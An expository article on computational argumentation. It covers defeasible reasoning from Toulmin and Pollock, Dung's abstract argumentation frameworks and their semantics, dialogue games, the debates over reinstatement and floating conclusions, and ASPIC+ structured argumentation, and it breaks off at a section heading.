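# Computational Argumentation Frameworks for Defeasible and Dialectical Reasoning

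## What computational argumentation is and where it came from

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents a dispute as a set of arguments and the objections between them, then calculates which arguments survive. It belongs to symbolic AI, which works with explicit statements and rules, and it borrows heavily from philosophy, logic and law. Researchers have applied it to legal reasoning, medicine, and negotiation between software agents. In *Computational Argumentation*, a course reader from Utrecht University, Prakken (2025) divides the subject into reasoning (what the available reasons support) and dialogue (how parties with different opinions should exchange reasons).

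### Conclusions that new facts overturn

Someone sees in the morning that the streets are wet and concludes that it rained. A neighbour then mentions that the city was cleaning the streets at dawn. The streets are still wet, and wet streets are still usually a sign of rain, but here they no longer support the conclusion that it rained.

Philosophers call this kind of inference *defeasible*, meaning that it gives good reason for its conclusion but further information can overturn it. Reasoning is *nonmonotonic* when adding information can remove a conclusion.

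A deductive prover, a program that derives only what its premises guarantee, does not behave this way. Classical logic is monotonic, which *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007) defines to mean that whatever follows from a set of sentences also follows from every larger set that contains it. Adding premises therefore leaves existing proofs intact. From "if the streets are wet, it rained" and "the streets are wet", the prover derives that it rained, and it still does so when the cleaning is added as a premise. If the premise that the night was dry is also added, the premises contradict each other, and classical logic allows the prover to derive anything.

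Writing exceptions into the rule, as in "if the streets are wet and nobody has cleaned them, it rained", doesn't solve the problem because the list of exceptions has no natural end. It would also have to include burst pipes, melting snow and fire hoses. A more serious problem is that the prover would have to establish that each exception is absent before it could conclude anything, whereas people draw the conclusion first and withdraw it if they hear of an exception.

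Defeasible reasoning involves more than exceptions to rules of thumb. Prakken's main example is a moral disagreement over whether a newspaper may report on a politician's illness. A argues that it may not, because health is a private matter, the politician objects, and newspapers may not publish private information against a person's will. B accepts these premises but rejects the conclusion, because the politician is a cabinet minister whose work the disease might affect, and newspapers may publish information of public significance. A accepts B's premises too, but replies that the disease is unlikely to affect the minister's work, and that privacy takes priority in that case. A's conclusion goes from warranted to unwarranted and back, though neither party withdraws a premise. In classical logic, B's counterargument would be pointless, because accepting A's premises would already commit B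 to A's conclusion.

A defender of classical logic can reply that B implicitly rejected a premise by reading the privacy principle more narrowly than A had stated it. Prakken grants that this is sometimes the best analysis. But if we always analyzed such disputes this way, nobody could say what the privacy principle meant until the dispute was over. People argue from principles whose exceptions they cannot list, so it seems more natural to treat B as supplying evidence of an exception.

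In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the American philosopher John Pollock argued that a great deal of everyday thinking about the world is defeasible. We conclude that a wall is grey because it looks grey, unless the lighting is dim. We expect dropped keys to fall because dropped keys usually do. Someone who reads 2:45 on one clock tower and then turns to read 2:45 on another concludes that the clocks agree, which assumes that the first did not jump in the meantime. Pollock argued that we cannot learn from experience that things mostly stay as they were. To learn that objects keep their properties, we have to recognise the same object twice, and recognising it already relies on its having kept most of them.

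Pollock also gave a test for telling the two kinds of argument apart. Nobody can rationally deny the conclusion of a deductive argument without denying a premise. But someone who has seen many white swans and concluded that all swans are white must give up that conclusion on seeing a black one, even though all the earlier observations remain true.

### Toulmin's layout

H. L. A. Hart took the term "defeasible" from law into legal philosophy in 1948, and Roderick Chisholm introduced it to the theory of knowledge in 1957. A year later, in *The Uses of Argument*, Stephen Toulmin attacked the assumption that every serious argument can take the form of a strict deduction. He proposed that lawyers' arguments were a better model for logic than geometers' proofs, and he divided an argument into six parts instead of just premises and a conclusion.

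Toulmin's standard example concerns the nationality of a man named Harry. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the parts, which come to this:

| Part | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the arguer must justify | Harry is a British subject |
| Datum | Supplies the fact on which the claim rests | Harry was born in Bermuda |
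| Warrant | Licenses the step from datum to claim | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject |
| Backing | Shows why the warrant holds | Certain statutes and legal provisions |
| Qualifier | Marks how strong the step is | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | Names circumstances that set the warrant aside | Both parents were aliens, or Harry became a naturalised American |

Two features of this layout mattered later. The first is that it separates the datum from the absence of a rebuttal. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British, while the fact that his parents were not aliens only rules out one way of defeating that presumption. A single list of conditions, like the one a deductive prover would need for the wet streets, would treat both facts alike.

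Backing also varies with the subject. Toulmin compared the warrant about Bermudans with "a whale will be a mammal" and "a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim". All three license the same kind of step, but the warrant about whales depends on a system of classification, the one about Bermudans on statutes, and the one about Saudi Arabians on statistics. What counts as a good reason therefore depends partly on the field, and no purely formal rule can settle it.

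Toulmin's layout had a large gap for computational use. Verheij (2005), in *Evaluating Arguments Based on Toulmin's Scheme*, points out that Toulmin described the structure of arguments but did not discuss how to evaluate them. He offered no counterpart to deductive validity, perhaps because he did not believe there was one. The omission is serious because of the rebuttal. If both of Harry's parents turn out to be aliens, the claim no longer follows, but the layout includes no procedure for reaching that conclusion. A program that stored all six parts would have no rule for applying the sixth, the rebuttal. The layout also has no way to handle a dispute over the evidence about the parents. Critics have also charged that it covers only a single step, with no provision for using one argument's claim as the next one's datum.

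### Pollock's two defeaters

Toulmin's rebuttal slot also mixes objections that work differently, and Pollock separated them. He started from the *prima facie* reason, a reason that creates a presumption. In his 1987 definition, reproduced in Verheij's 2009 chapter, P is a prima facie reason for Q when P is a reason to believe Q, but P together with some further fact R, consistent with P, would no longer be a reason to believe Q. Any such R is a *defeater*.

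A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. If a wet street is the reason for thinking that it rained overnight, a weather station's record of a dry night is a rebutting defeater.

An *undercutting* defeater breaks the link between a reason and its conclusion without being evidence against the conclusion. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) gives the example of an object that looks red, which is a prima facie reason to believe that it is red. If the observer learns that a red light is shining on the object, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not, it becomes unreasonable to go on inferring that the object is red. But the light is no evidence that the object is some other colour, since red things look red under red light too. The observer has lost the assurance that the object would not look red unless it were red. Similarly, the street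 cleaning stops the wet street from being evidence of rain, but it is not evidence of a dry night.

A reasoner faced with a rebuttal has two opposed reasons and must compare them. An undercutter removes the original reason, so there is nothing to compare, and unless the reasoner has other reasons, the right response is to have no opinion. Rebuttal is also mutual, since each conclusion denies the other, while undercutting goes only one way.

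Defeaters can themselves be defeated. In Pollock's continuation of the swan example, an ornithologist named Herbert announces that not all swans are white, which rebuts the generalisation. Then Simon, who is very reliable, reports that Herbert is incompetent. This gives no reason to think that Herbert is wrong about swans, since an incompetent person may be right by accident. But Herbert's statement no longer counts as evidence, so the original generalisation is justified again. This recovery is usually called *reinstatement*, and a system must reproduce it to follow even a short argument.

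Pollock maintained that these two defeaters suffice to describe all defeat. Prakken's reader lists a third kind of objection, which denies a premise, as when someone answers "Tweety flies, because it is a bird" with "Tweety is not a bird". The two views differ less than they seem to, because Pollock treated the starting points of reasoning as given, ultimately by perception. Any other premise was the conclusion of an earlier step, and an objector could attack it there. Later systems count the attack on a premise separately because the parties in a courtroom or a debate dispute the starting points as well. Denying a premise is also the only way to attack a strictly deductive argument, since its premises guarantee its conclusion.

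### The same need in artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence researchers came to defeasible reasoning around 1980, without knowing the philosophical literature on it. According to Pollock, they reached it through the frame problem, the difficulty of telling a program what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. Philosophers were also unaware of the work in AI. Pollock recalled that he worked out a formal account of defeasible reasoning in 1979 but left it unpublished for years because no one in philosophy seemed likely to be interested.

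The logician Raymond Reiter proposed rules that apply by default. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated their conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject. A default has a prerequisite, a list of assumptions and a conclusion. It yields the conclusion when the prerequisite holds and nothing the reasoner ends up believing contradicts the assumptions. Verheij's 2009 chapter translates Harry into this notation:

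*Harry was born in Bermuda : it is consistent to assume that his parents were not both aliens, and that he has not become a naturalised American / Harry is a British subject.*

If we know only Harry's birthplace, the default applies and we conclude that he is British. If we then learn that both his parents were aliens, the first assumption fails, so the default no longer applies and we drop the conclusion. Reiter thus supplied the evaluation that Toulmin had left out. However, the list of exceptions is closed. The default is also part of the input, so no one can argue for or against it, and the scheme has no place for Toulmin's backing.

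John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, developed a different method called circumscription, which assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. McCarthy's *Circumscription* describes the results as conjectures that the known facts include all the relevant ones. Marvin Minsky doubted that logic of any sort would be adequate. In a 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, he used the flight of birds as a counterexample. Birds fly, apart from ostriches, dead birds and whatever other exceptions anyone might think of. McCarthy's draft *A Bird Can Fly* (1982) defended circumscription against this challenge.

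By the end of the decade there were many such logics, and their definitions had little in common on the surface. Pollock judged them "mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically naïve", because they could not accommodate the kinds of defeasible reasoning that people use. Pollock was a rival and admitted to bias. His approach was also closer to these logics than his judgment suggests. In a 1994 paper, he had noted a close parallel between prima facie reasons and Reiter's defaults. The default corresponding to a reason assumes that each of the reason's defeaters is false.

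### What Dung left out

Several researchers then suspected that argument was the common factor. Toni, Polberg, Booth and colleagues (2022), in the preface to *Computational Models of Argument*, trace the idea from Pollock's 1987 work through Fangzhen Lin and Yoav Shoham in 1989 to a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung, then at the Asian Institute of Technology in Bangkok. Dung's paper became the foundation of the field.

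Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation recording which of them attack which. It can be drawn as dots and arrows. The framework leaves out what an argument consists of and why it counts as an objection to another. Whether an argument is acceptable depends only on whether its defenders can answer its attackers, a principle that Dung summed up in the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best.

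Dung's framework unified several earlier systems. To translate Reiter's logic, for example, Dung took an argument to be a conclusion together with the assumptions its derivation needs, and let one argument attack another when its conclusion contradicts one of the other's assumptions. In Harry's case, the argument for British nationality assumes that his parents were not both aliens. The report that they were is a second argument, which assumes nothing. Its conclusion contradicts the first argument's assumption, so the graph has two dots and one arrow. Dung proved that the sets of conclusions Reiter's logic permits correspond exactly to the sets of arguments selected by one of the framework's acceptance rules. Similar translations covered Pollock's system and logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical rules. On this view, the systems differed only in how they built their arguments,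 so anything proved about frameworks in general holds for all of them.

Dung acknowledged that no proof could show the theory to be the correct account of human argument, so he offered two demonstrations of its reach. One was this family of translations. In the other, he showed that the same definitions recover known solutions in game theory and the stable marriage problem. These results are strong evidence that the abstraction is mathematically natural. They bear much less on whether people judge arguments this way, which is a question for experiment.

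An arrow in the graph records only that one argument objects to another. Before drawing it, somebody has to decide whether the objection is real, whether it rebuts or undercuts, and how weighty it is. The calculation uses the graph without checking these decisions.

### From arguments to conclusions

Dung accordingly divided an argumentation system into a unit that generates the arguments and attacks and a unit that processes them. The processing unit needs only two rules: accept an argument if it is not defeated, and count it as defeated if an accepted argument attacks it. In fuller detail, and leaving room for what Dung's abstraction omits, the work runs in this order:

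1. **Build the arguments.** From the available facts and rules, construct every relevant argument. New information never destroys an argument at this stage; it can only add more. In the case of the wet streets, suppose there are three. A: the streets are wet, so it rained. B: the neighbour says that the city cleaned the streets, so their being wet is no sign of rain. C: the neighbour was talking about a different street, so the report is no evidence about this one.
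2. **Find the attacks.** B undercuts A, and C undercuts B. Many systems then ask whether each attack succeeds, given how strong the two arguments are. The grounds for comparing them might be the reliability of a sensor, the expertise of an adviser or the rank of a court, and the parties may argue about those grounds too, as A did in the newspaper dispute.
3. **Evaluate the graph.** Nothing attacks C, so it stands. B therefore falls, and with B gone A stands again.
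4. **Read off the conclusions.** It rained.

This explains nonmonotonicity. Once built, an argument remains an argument, and only its status changes as others are added to the graph. A was accepted before anyone had heard from the neighbour, rejected after B, and accepted again after C.

The evaluation in step 3 was easy because one argument had no attackers, and the rest followed from it. Pollock gives a case with no such argument. Two people in a windowless room hear from Jones, whom they trust, that it is raining, and then from Smith, whom they trust equally, that it is not. Each report attacks the other. Accepting Jones and rejecting Smith satisfies the two rules, and so does the reverse. Pollock thought it clear that the people in the room should believe neither.

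## Deciding which arguments stand in a graph of attacks

The two rules that settled the case of the wet streets allow either Jones's report or Smith's to stand, but don't determine which. Dung's solution was to look for sets of arguments that a reasonable person could hold together and defend against every objection in the graph. A rule that selects such sets is a *semantics*, and the sets it selects are its *extensions*. Dung defined several semantics, which agree on easy graphs but differ on harder ones.

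### Four arguments about a burglary

Here, the arrows in an argumentation framework show only the attacks that still count after any comparison of strength. A framework with four arguments is enough to show most of the theory. In it, *a* and *b* attack each other, both attack *c*, and *c* attacks *d*. This example appears in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, a survey by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, and in Prakken's reader.

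Suppose that the police suspect a woman of a burglary, and the arguments are these:

- *d*: She denies it and is usually truthful, so she is innocent.
- *c*: She has no alibi, so her denial is worth nothing.
- *a*: A waiter remembers serving her in Leeds at the time, so she was in Leeds.
- *b*: A ticket inspector remembers her on a train near Bristol at the time, so she was near Bristol.

She cannot have been in both places, so *a* and *b* attack each other. Either one would give her an alibi, so both attack *c*.

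A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. In this graph, seven of the sixteen possible sets are conflict-free: the empty set, the four sets with a single argument, {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *d*}.

A set *defends* an argument if each of that argument's attackers is attacked by at least one member of the set. The set {*a*} defends *d*, because *a* attacks *c*, which is *d*'s only attacker. It also defends *a* itself, because *a* attacks *b* in return.

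A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. This rules out {*c*}, because *c* does not attack either of its attackers, *a* and *b*. It also rules out {*d*}, because *d* does not attack its attacker, *c*. Five admissible sets remain: the empty set, {*a*}, {*b*}, {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *d*}. The empty set is admissible in every framework because it has nothing to defend.

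The remaining definitions are shortest in terms of the *characteristic function* F, which takes a set S and returns every argument that S defends:

F(S) = {x : S defends x}

In the burglary graph, F({*a*}) = {*a*, *d*} and F({*a*, *d*}) = {*a*, *d*}. The empty set defends only unattacked arguments, and every argument in this graph is attacked, so F(∅) = ∅. A conflict-free set S is admissible exactly when S ⊆ F(S).

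A *complete extension* is a conflict-free set for which S = F(S), so it contains everything it defends and nothing else. The set {*a*} fails. Someone who accepts the waiter's story has already answered the only objection to *d*, and has no grounds for leaving *d* out. The complete extensions are therefore ∅, {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *d*}, and Dung's three main semantics choose among them:

- The *grounded extension* is the smallest complete extension. Every framework has exactly one, and here it is empty.
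- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Here there are two, {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *d*}.
- A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Since {*a*, *d*} attacks both *b* and *c*, and {*b*, *d*} attacks both *a* and *c*, both are stable as well.

When there are several extensions, an argument is *credulously accepted* if it belongs to at least one of them and *sceptically accepted* if it belongs to all of them. Under preferred semantics, *a* and *b* are credulously accepted, *d* is sceptically accepted and *c* is rejected. Under grounded semantics, none of the four is accepted. Whether to believe the suspect therefore depends on the choice of semantics.

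### Computing the grounded extension

The grounded extension is the only one of the three with a simple recipe. Start from the empty set and apply F repeatedly. F(∅) contains the arguments with no attackers, F(F(∅)) adds whatever those arguments defend, and so on until a round adds nothing new. Adding members to a set never costs it a defence, so the sequence only grows, and in a finite graph it must stop after at most as many rounds as there are arguments. (The cost of finding the other extensions is a bigger problem, and a later section deals with it.)

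In the wet streets example, the first round accepts C, the claim that the neighbour meant a different street. The second round adds A, the argument that it rained, because C attacks A's attacker. The third adds nothing. In the burglary graph, the first round accepts nothing, so the procedure stops. Every argument that grounded semantics accepts is either unattacked or defended, directly or through a chain of defences, by unattacked arguments.

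Pollock's definition of a justified argument looks quite different, but Dung proved that it is equivalent to grounded semantics whenever each argument has finitely many attackers. In Pollock's definition, every argument is in at level 0, and an argument is in at each later level exactly when no argument that was in at the previous level attacks it. An argument is justified if it is in at every level from some point on. The two weather reports attack each other, so both are in at level 0, out at level 1, in again at level 2, and so on, which means that neither is justified, as Pollock intended.

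### Labels instead of sets

The same theory can work with labels. Give each argument one of three labels, *in*, *out* or *undecided*, according to these conditions:

1. An argument is in if and only if all its attackers are out.
2. An argument is out if and only if at least one of its attackers is in.
3. Every other argument is undecided.

An argument with no attackers is always labelled "in". The labellings that meet these conditions correspond one-to-one with the complete extensions, and each extension consists of the arguments labelled "in". The burglary graph has three complete extensions.

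| *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Extension | Which semantics selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | ∅ | Grounded |
| in | out | out | in | {*a*, *d*} | Preferred and stable |
| out | in | out | in | {*b*, *d*} | Preferred and stable |

The grounded labelling has the most undecided arguments, preferred labellings have as many arguments labelled "in" as possible, and a stable labelling has no undecided arguments.

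Labels also distinguish rejected arguments from undecided ones, which the extension alone does not. An undecided argument can still prevent another from being accepted. Prakken gives the example of Dixon, who lives in Chicago and therefore presumably has a gun. Against this, Dixon is a Quaker, so he is a pacifist, so he has no gun. But Dixon is also a Republican, so he is not a pacifist. The Quaker and Republican arguments attack each other, and both are undecided. Because the Quaker argument has not been rejected, it keeps the argument that Dixon has a gun undecided too. Prakken calls such arguments "zombie arguments".

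### Arguments in a circle

Dung proved that a finite graph with no cycles has exactly one complete extension, which is grounded, preferred and stable. The semantics can therefore disagree on a finite graph only if it contains a cycle, a chain of attacks that leads back to where it started. The cycle in the burglary graph has length two. A cycle of odd length can instead leave a graph with no stable extension.

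Suppose three witnesses each testify that another is a liar, so that *x* attacks *y*, *y* attacks *z*, and *z* attacks *x*. If *x* is in, then *y* is out, so *z* is in because its only attacker is out, and *x* must be out. If *x* is out, then *y* is in, *z* is out, and *x* must be in. Both assumptions lead to a contradiction, so the only possible labelling leaves all three undecided. The grounded extension and the only preferred extension are therefore empty. There is no stable extension, because a conflict-free set can contain at most one of the three arguments, and that argument attacks only one of the other two. An argument that attacks itself is the shortest cycle with this problem.

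If three witnesses each attack the next in a circle, and nothing outside the circle attacks any of them, the whole graph has no stable extension, even if the rest of it is about something else. Sceptical acceptance also becomes meaningless, because when there are no extensions, every argument trivially belongs to all of them. A finite graph with no odd cycles always has a stable extension, and it follows from Dung's results that its preferred and stable extensions are the same.

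When Dung wrote, many researchers in logic programming held that a set of rules with no stable outcome must contain a mistake. Dung's counterexample was a matchmaking problem. Each possible couple is an argument, and one couple attacks another if they share a member who prefers the first match. A man and a woman love each other, while three other people are in a love triangle, each in love with the next. No arrangement of the three is stable, so the framework has no stable extension. Its one preferred extension contains only the man and woman who love each other. Dung argued that the description is correct and that any fault lies in the situation it describes.

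He found a similar case in economics. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had defined the solutions of a cooperative game in a way that coincides with stable extensions, and hoped that every game would have one. Lucas later constructed a ten-person game with no solution, and Shubik pointed out that such games can represent meaningful economies. These cases are a good argument against treating every missing stable extension as a bug. But they don't show that preferred semantics gives a useful answer on an odd cycle, since it accepts nothing in the example of the three witnesses.

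### Winning an argument against an opponent

The definitions so far classify all the arguments at once. Often someone only wants to know about one, and then there is a more natural procedure, a discussion between a *proponent*, who puts the argument forward, and an *opponent*. Prakken's reader gives the version for grounded semantics:

1. The proponent opens with the argument under test, and the players then take turns.
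2. The opponent may play any argument that attacks the proponent's last one.
3. The proponent must answer with an argument that attacks the opponent's last one and that this last one does not attack in return. The proponent may not repeat an earlier move.
4. A player who has no legal move loses.

An argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a *winning strategy*, a way to win whatever the opponent plays. Winning one discussion does not guarantee that such a strategy exists. Suppose two arguments attack the opening one, and the proponent can answer only one of them. The proponent wins if the opponent plays that one but loses if the opponent plays the other.

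The proof that the game and the extension coincide has two parts. If the proponent can always win, every line of play ends in a proponent's argument with no attackers, which the first application of F accepts. Each earlier proponent's argument is accepted once F has accepted a reply to each of its attackers, so working backwards, the opening argument is accepted too. Conversely, if F accepts an argument in some round, then every objection to it has a reply that F accepted in an earlier round. By always choosing the reply that was accepted earliest, the proponent eventually reaches an argument with no attackers, and the opponent has no move left.

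In the case of the wet streets, the proponent plays A, the opponent plays B, the proponent plays C, and the opponent has no reply. When the proponent instead defends *d*, the suspect's innocence, the opponent plays *c*, that she has no alibi. The proponent answers with the waiter's argument, and the opponent answers with the inspector's. To continue, the proponent needs an argument that attacks the inspector's and is not attacked by it in return, and there is none. Using the inspector's argument first fails in the same way, so *d* is not in the grounded extension.

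The rules deliberately favour the opponent, because grounded acceptance is meant to be hard to earn. A more lenient game tests credulous acceptance under preferred semantics. Jha, Belardinelli and Toni (2019), in *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory*, describe both games with the same tree of possible moves. For grounded acceptance, the proponent must answer every move and every line must be finite. Credulous acceptance allows infinite lines, as long as no argument is played by both sides. In the lenient game, the proponent can answer the inspector with the waiter, the opponent can reply with the inspector, and so on without end, so the proponent always has an answer and *d* is accepted. Jha and colleagues turned such trees into models that a model checker, a program that tests whether a system has a stated property, can search for a winning strategy.

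### Older logics in the new form

Dung's translation of Reiter's default logic relies on stable semantics. Each set of conclusions that Reiter allows matches one stable extension.

The result for logic programming is similar. A logic program may have rules such as "it rained if the streets are wet and not cleaned", where "not cleaned" means that the program cannot derive that they were cleaned. Dung built the graph as for Reiter's logic, with the "not" conditions as the assumptions. The two leading accounts of what such a program means were its *stable models*, which correspond to the stable extensions of the graph, and its *well-founded model*, which corresponds to the grounded extension.

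Conversely, a logic program can represent an attack graph. The program consists of the two rules from the end of the previous section, that an argument is accepted if it is not defeated and defeated if an accepted argument attacks it, plus one fact for each attack in the graph. Its stable models correspond to the graph's stable extensions, and its well-founded model corresponds to the grounded extension.

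One practical benefit is that people can change a logic's semantics without changing its rules. For example, applying the default "if it is consistent to assume that *p* is false, conclude *p*" destroys the assumption it needs, but if the default is not applied, the assumption holds and the default must be applied. Reiter's logic then permits no set of conclusions, so a reasoner who also knows an unrelated fact *q* cannot conclude even *q*. In the graph, the default yields an argument that attacks itself, and preferred semantics drops this argument and keeps *q*. A defender of Reiter might say that the rules have a bug that should be fixed first, but Dung answered that the preferred extension reveals where the bug is.

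### Does an argument recover when its attacker falls?

All these semantics satisfy reinstatement. When a new argument attacks the evidence behind an objection, as in the wet streets example, almost everyone agrees that the original argument recovers.

The American philosopher John Horty objected to a narrower pattern, in which all three arguments clash over their final conclusions. Horty (2001), in *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning*, criticised two logics designed with legal reasoning in mind, one of them by Prakken and Giovanni Sartor. Prakken's reply, *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, sets out the counterexamples. In one, Tweety is a bird, so it flies; it is a penguin, so it does not fly; it is a magic penguin, so it flies. A more specific reason beats a more general one, so the magic penguin argument defeats the penguin argument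 and the bird argument stands again. But surely Tweety flies because of the magic, not because it is a bird.

Here the conclusion is at least correct. In another example it isn't:

- Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires.
- New Microsoft employees tend to have less than half a million.
- New Microsoft employees in department X tend to have at least half a million.

Jeff is a new employee in department X. The third generalisation defeats the second, so the first is reinstated and the system concludes that Jeff is a millionaire, although nothing in the evidence supports this.

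Prakken agrees that the conclusion is wrong but attributes the error to the graph, which omits an argument. New employees are atypical of Microsoft employees, whatever is true of department X. This argument undercuts the first generalisation, and the third generalisation doesn't attack it. Once it is added to the graph, the argument that Jeff is a millionaire stays defeated, without giving up the principle of reinstatement.

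Prakken also gives examples in which recovery seems right. Suppose three witnesses testify about a death. John says that the suspect stabbed the victim. Bob, who is more credible than John, says that the suspect did not kill the victim. Al, who is more credible than Bob, says that the suspect did kill the victim. Once Bob is overruled, no reason remains to disbelieve John about the stabbing. Whether recovery is right depends on the subject matter, because statistics about a narrow group replace statistics about a wider one, whereas a more credible witness only outweighs a less credible one.

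This seems to me the better side of the argument, but reinstatement is now safe only if the person who builds the graph knows when to add the extra undercutter. Prakken warns against adjusting the formalisation case by case until it yields the desired answer, and leaves the general principles for formalising properly to further research.

### Should the suspect go free?

The dispute over *d* is sharper because the semantics themselves disagree. The case for accepting *d* is that she has an alibi whether the waiter or the inspector is right, so *c*, the only objection to *d*, fails either way. Researchers call *d* a *floating argument* because its status depends on an unresolved conflict. Grounded semantics cannot accept such an argument, and Prakken reports that people generally consider this a weakness.

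Preferred extensions can also share a conclusion without sharing an argument for it. For example, Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland, which suggests that he is Dutch, but he has a Norwegian name, which suggests that he is Norwegian. Dutch people and Norwegians both like ice skating, so each of the two preferred extensions contains a different argument that he likes skating.

Horty also attacked this inference, in a 2002 paper. In his example, a man must decide quickly whether to make an investment, and both his rich parents are dying. His sister has spoken to them and says that their father will leave him nothing but their mother will leave him enough. His brother has also spoken to them and says the reverse. On either account he will have the money, but Horty thought it reasonable to hold back, because such a flat contradiction is a reason to doubt both siblings. If he is right, floating conclusions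 cannot be valid as a matter of logic.

Prakken replies that this example brings in extra information. The doubt comes from a further principle, that conflicting testimony discredits its sources, and this principle is an argument that belongs in the graph. This argument defeats the inference to the floating conclusion, which is defeasible like any other. The skating example involves no such principle, and its floating conclusion looks fine.

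The burglary example raises the same doubt, since a suspect with two incompatible alibis is not obviously better off than one with none. We can add an argument *e*, that the two witnesses contradict each other and neither is reliable, and let it attack both *a* and *b*. Nothing attacks *e*, so it is in, *a* and *b* are out, *c* is in and *d* is out. All the semantics now give this result, so her denial *d*, which was sceptically accepted before *e* was added, is rejected.

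Whether *d* should stand depends partly on whether the graph is complete. If it is, Prakken, in his reader, calls neither semantics wrong. He treats them as different senses in which an argument can be justified, since the arguments defending *d* are themselves only defensible. Which sense matters depends on the use. A judge deciding on guilt should be sceptical, while a software agent with two conflicting goals may do well to pick one and pursue it.

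### Beyond one argument attacking another

In Dung's frameworks, each attack runs from one argument to one other, but some objections need several arguments together. Nielsen and Parsons, in *A generalization of Dung's Abstract Framework for Argumentation*, give an example in which there is a nail in Jack's antique coffee table and Joe dislikes Jack. Neither fact alone undermines the claim that Joe didn't hammer in the nail, but together they do. Merging the two into one argument creates a problem, because the merged argument might stand in a graph where one of its halves is defeated. Nielsen and Parsons instead let a set of arguments attack jointly, and show that all of Dung's results have counterparts in this setting. Brewka and Woltran (2010), in *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, give each node its own acceptance condition, a function that determines its status from the status of the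 nodes pointing to it. Dung's frameworks are the special case in which a node is accepted when none of those nodes is. Other conditions can express support as well as attack. For instance, a plea of self-defence might stand only if there is a witness for it who is not known to be a liar.

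## Building arguments and attacks from premises and rules: ASPIC+ and its rivals

In the burglary graph, the four arguments and the attacks between them were given. *Structured argumentation* builds the arguments from premises and rules, then derives the attacks from the arguments' structure.

Much of this work uses ASPIC+, which grew out of a European research project from 2004 to 2007. Prakken developed it further with Sanjay Modgil, a computer scientist at King's College London. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) presents it as a framework for specifying systems that leaves most choices to the user. The user supplies a language, rules, premises and a ranking, and ASPIC+ determines how these combine into one of Dung's graphs.

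### From premises to arguments

The ingredients, apart from the ranking, are these:

- A formal *language* contains every statement that the parties might make. In the simplest case, it consists of basic statements such as "it rained" and their negations.
- A *contrariness* function lists, for each statement, the statements that conflict with it. Conflict is usually mutual, as between "it rained" and "it did not rain", but it can also run one way. Proof of guilt conflicts with the assumption that there is no such proof, while the assumption is no objection to the proof.
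- A *strict rule*, written with →, guarantees its conclusion if its conditions hold. A *defeasible rule*, written with ⇒, only creates a presumption. A defeasible rule can have a name, and the name is itself a statement in the language, meaning that the rule applies.
- A *knowledge base* holds the premises. Some are *axioms*, which nobody may dispute, and the rest are *ordinary premises*, which are uncertain.

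The strict rules can include every valid inference of classical logic or state facts about one subject, such as that bachelors are unmarried. *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* (2025) says that arguably the most widely used version resembles logic programming. This version's rules connect basic statements, as in "bird ⇒ flies".

Every premise is an argument by itself. If the conclusions of several arguments match the conditions of a rule, applying the rule to them gives a larger argument. Repeating this step produces a tree with the premises as its leaves and the final conclusion at its root. Each smaller tree inside it is a *subargument*.

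In Modgil and Prakken's running example, some joggers see John in Holland Park one morning. Because our senses are usually accurate, they conclude that he was there, and because Holland Park is in London, they conclude that he was in London:

*The joggers saw John in Holland Park ⇒ John was in Holland Park → John was in London*

### Where an objector can attack

One of the three kinds of attack in ASPIC+ is *undermining*, which denies an ordinary premise. If the joggers had simply assumed that John was in Holland Park, Jan could undermine their argument by saying that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time.

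*Rebutting* denies the conclusion of a defeasible step. The joggers inferred that John was in the park from having seen him, rather than assuming it, so Jan's story rebuts that intermediate conclusion.

An *undercutting* argument concludes that a defeasible rule does not apply. The joggers learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in Holland Park that morning and that Jan, the witness, is his friend. The rule that witnesses usually tell the truth doesn't cover witnesses with a reason to lie, so the joggers conclude that it doesn't apply to Jan. Formally, the conclusion of an undercutting argument is the negation of the rule's name.

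An objector cannot attack an axiom, a strict step or the conclusion of a strict step. Nobody can rebut "John was in London" directly, because he must have been in London if he was in Holland Park. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has to attack an earlier part of the argument.

The conflict must also come from the attacking argument's final conclusion. Suppose someone argues that Tweety is a penguin, so it doesn't fly, so it has no wings. The part that ends with "it doesn't fly" attacks the claim that Tweety flies, but the longer argument does not. If it did, every extension of the argument to a further consequence would also be an attacker, and classical logic allows infinitely many such extensions.

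The ban on attacking strict conclusions is controversial. Prakken reports an example from Caminada and colleagues in which John says that Bob will attend the AAMAS and IJCAI conferences because both have accepted his papers. Mary replies that Bob's budget covers only one trip. But "Bob will attend both" follows strictly from the two separate claims, so ASPIC+ does not let her attack it. She has to say that Bob can't attend AAMAS because he will attend IJCAI, or the reverse, and she has no reason to believe either.

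Caminada and colleagues therefore proposed a variant, ASPIC−, in which Mary can make her objection directly. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a tool that uses this variant to let people explore arguments in ordinary language, and cites an empirical study that found the variant closer to how people evaluate arguments. However, under preferred and stable semantics, allowing such objections can make the accepted conclusions jointly inconsistent.

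### When an attack becomes a defeat

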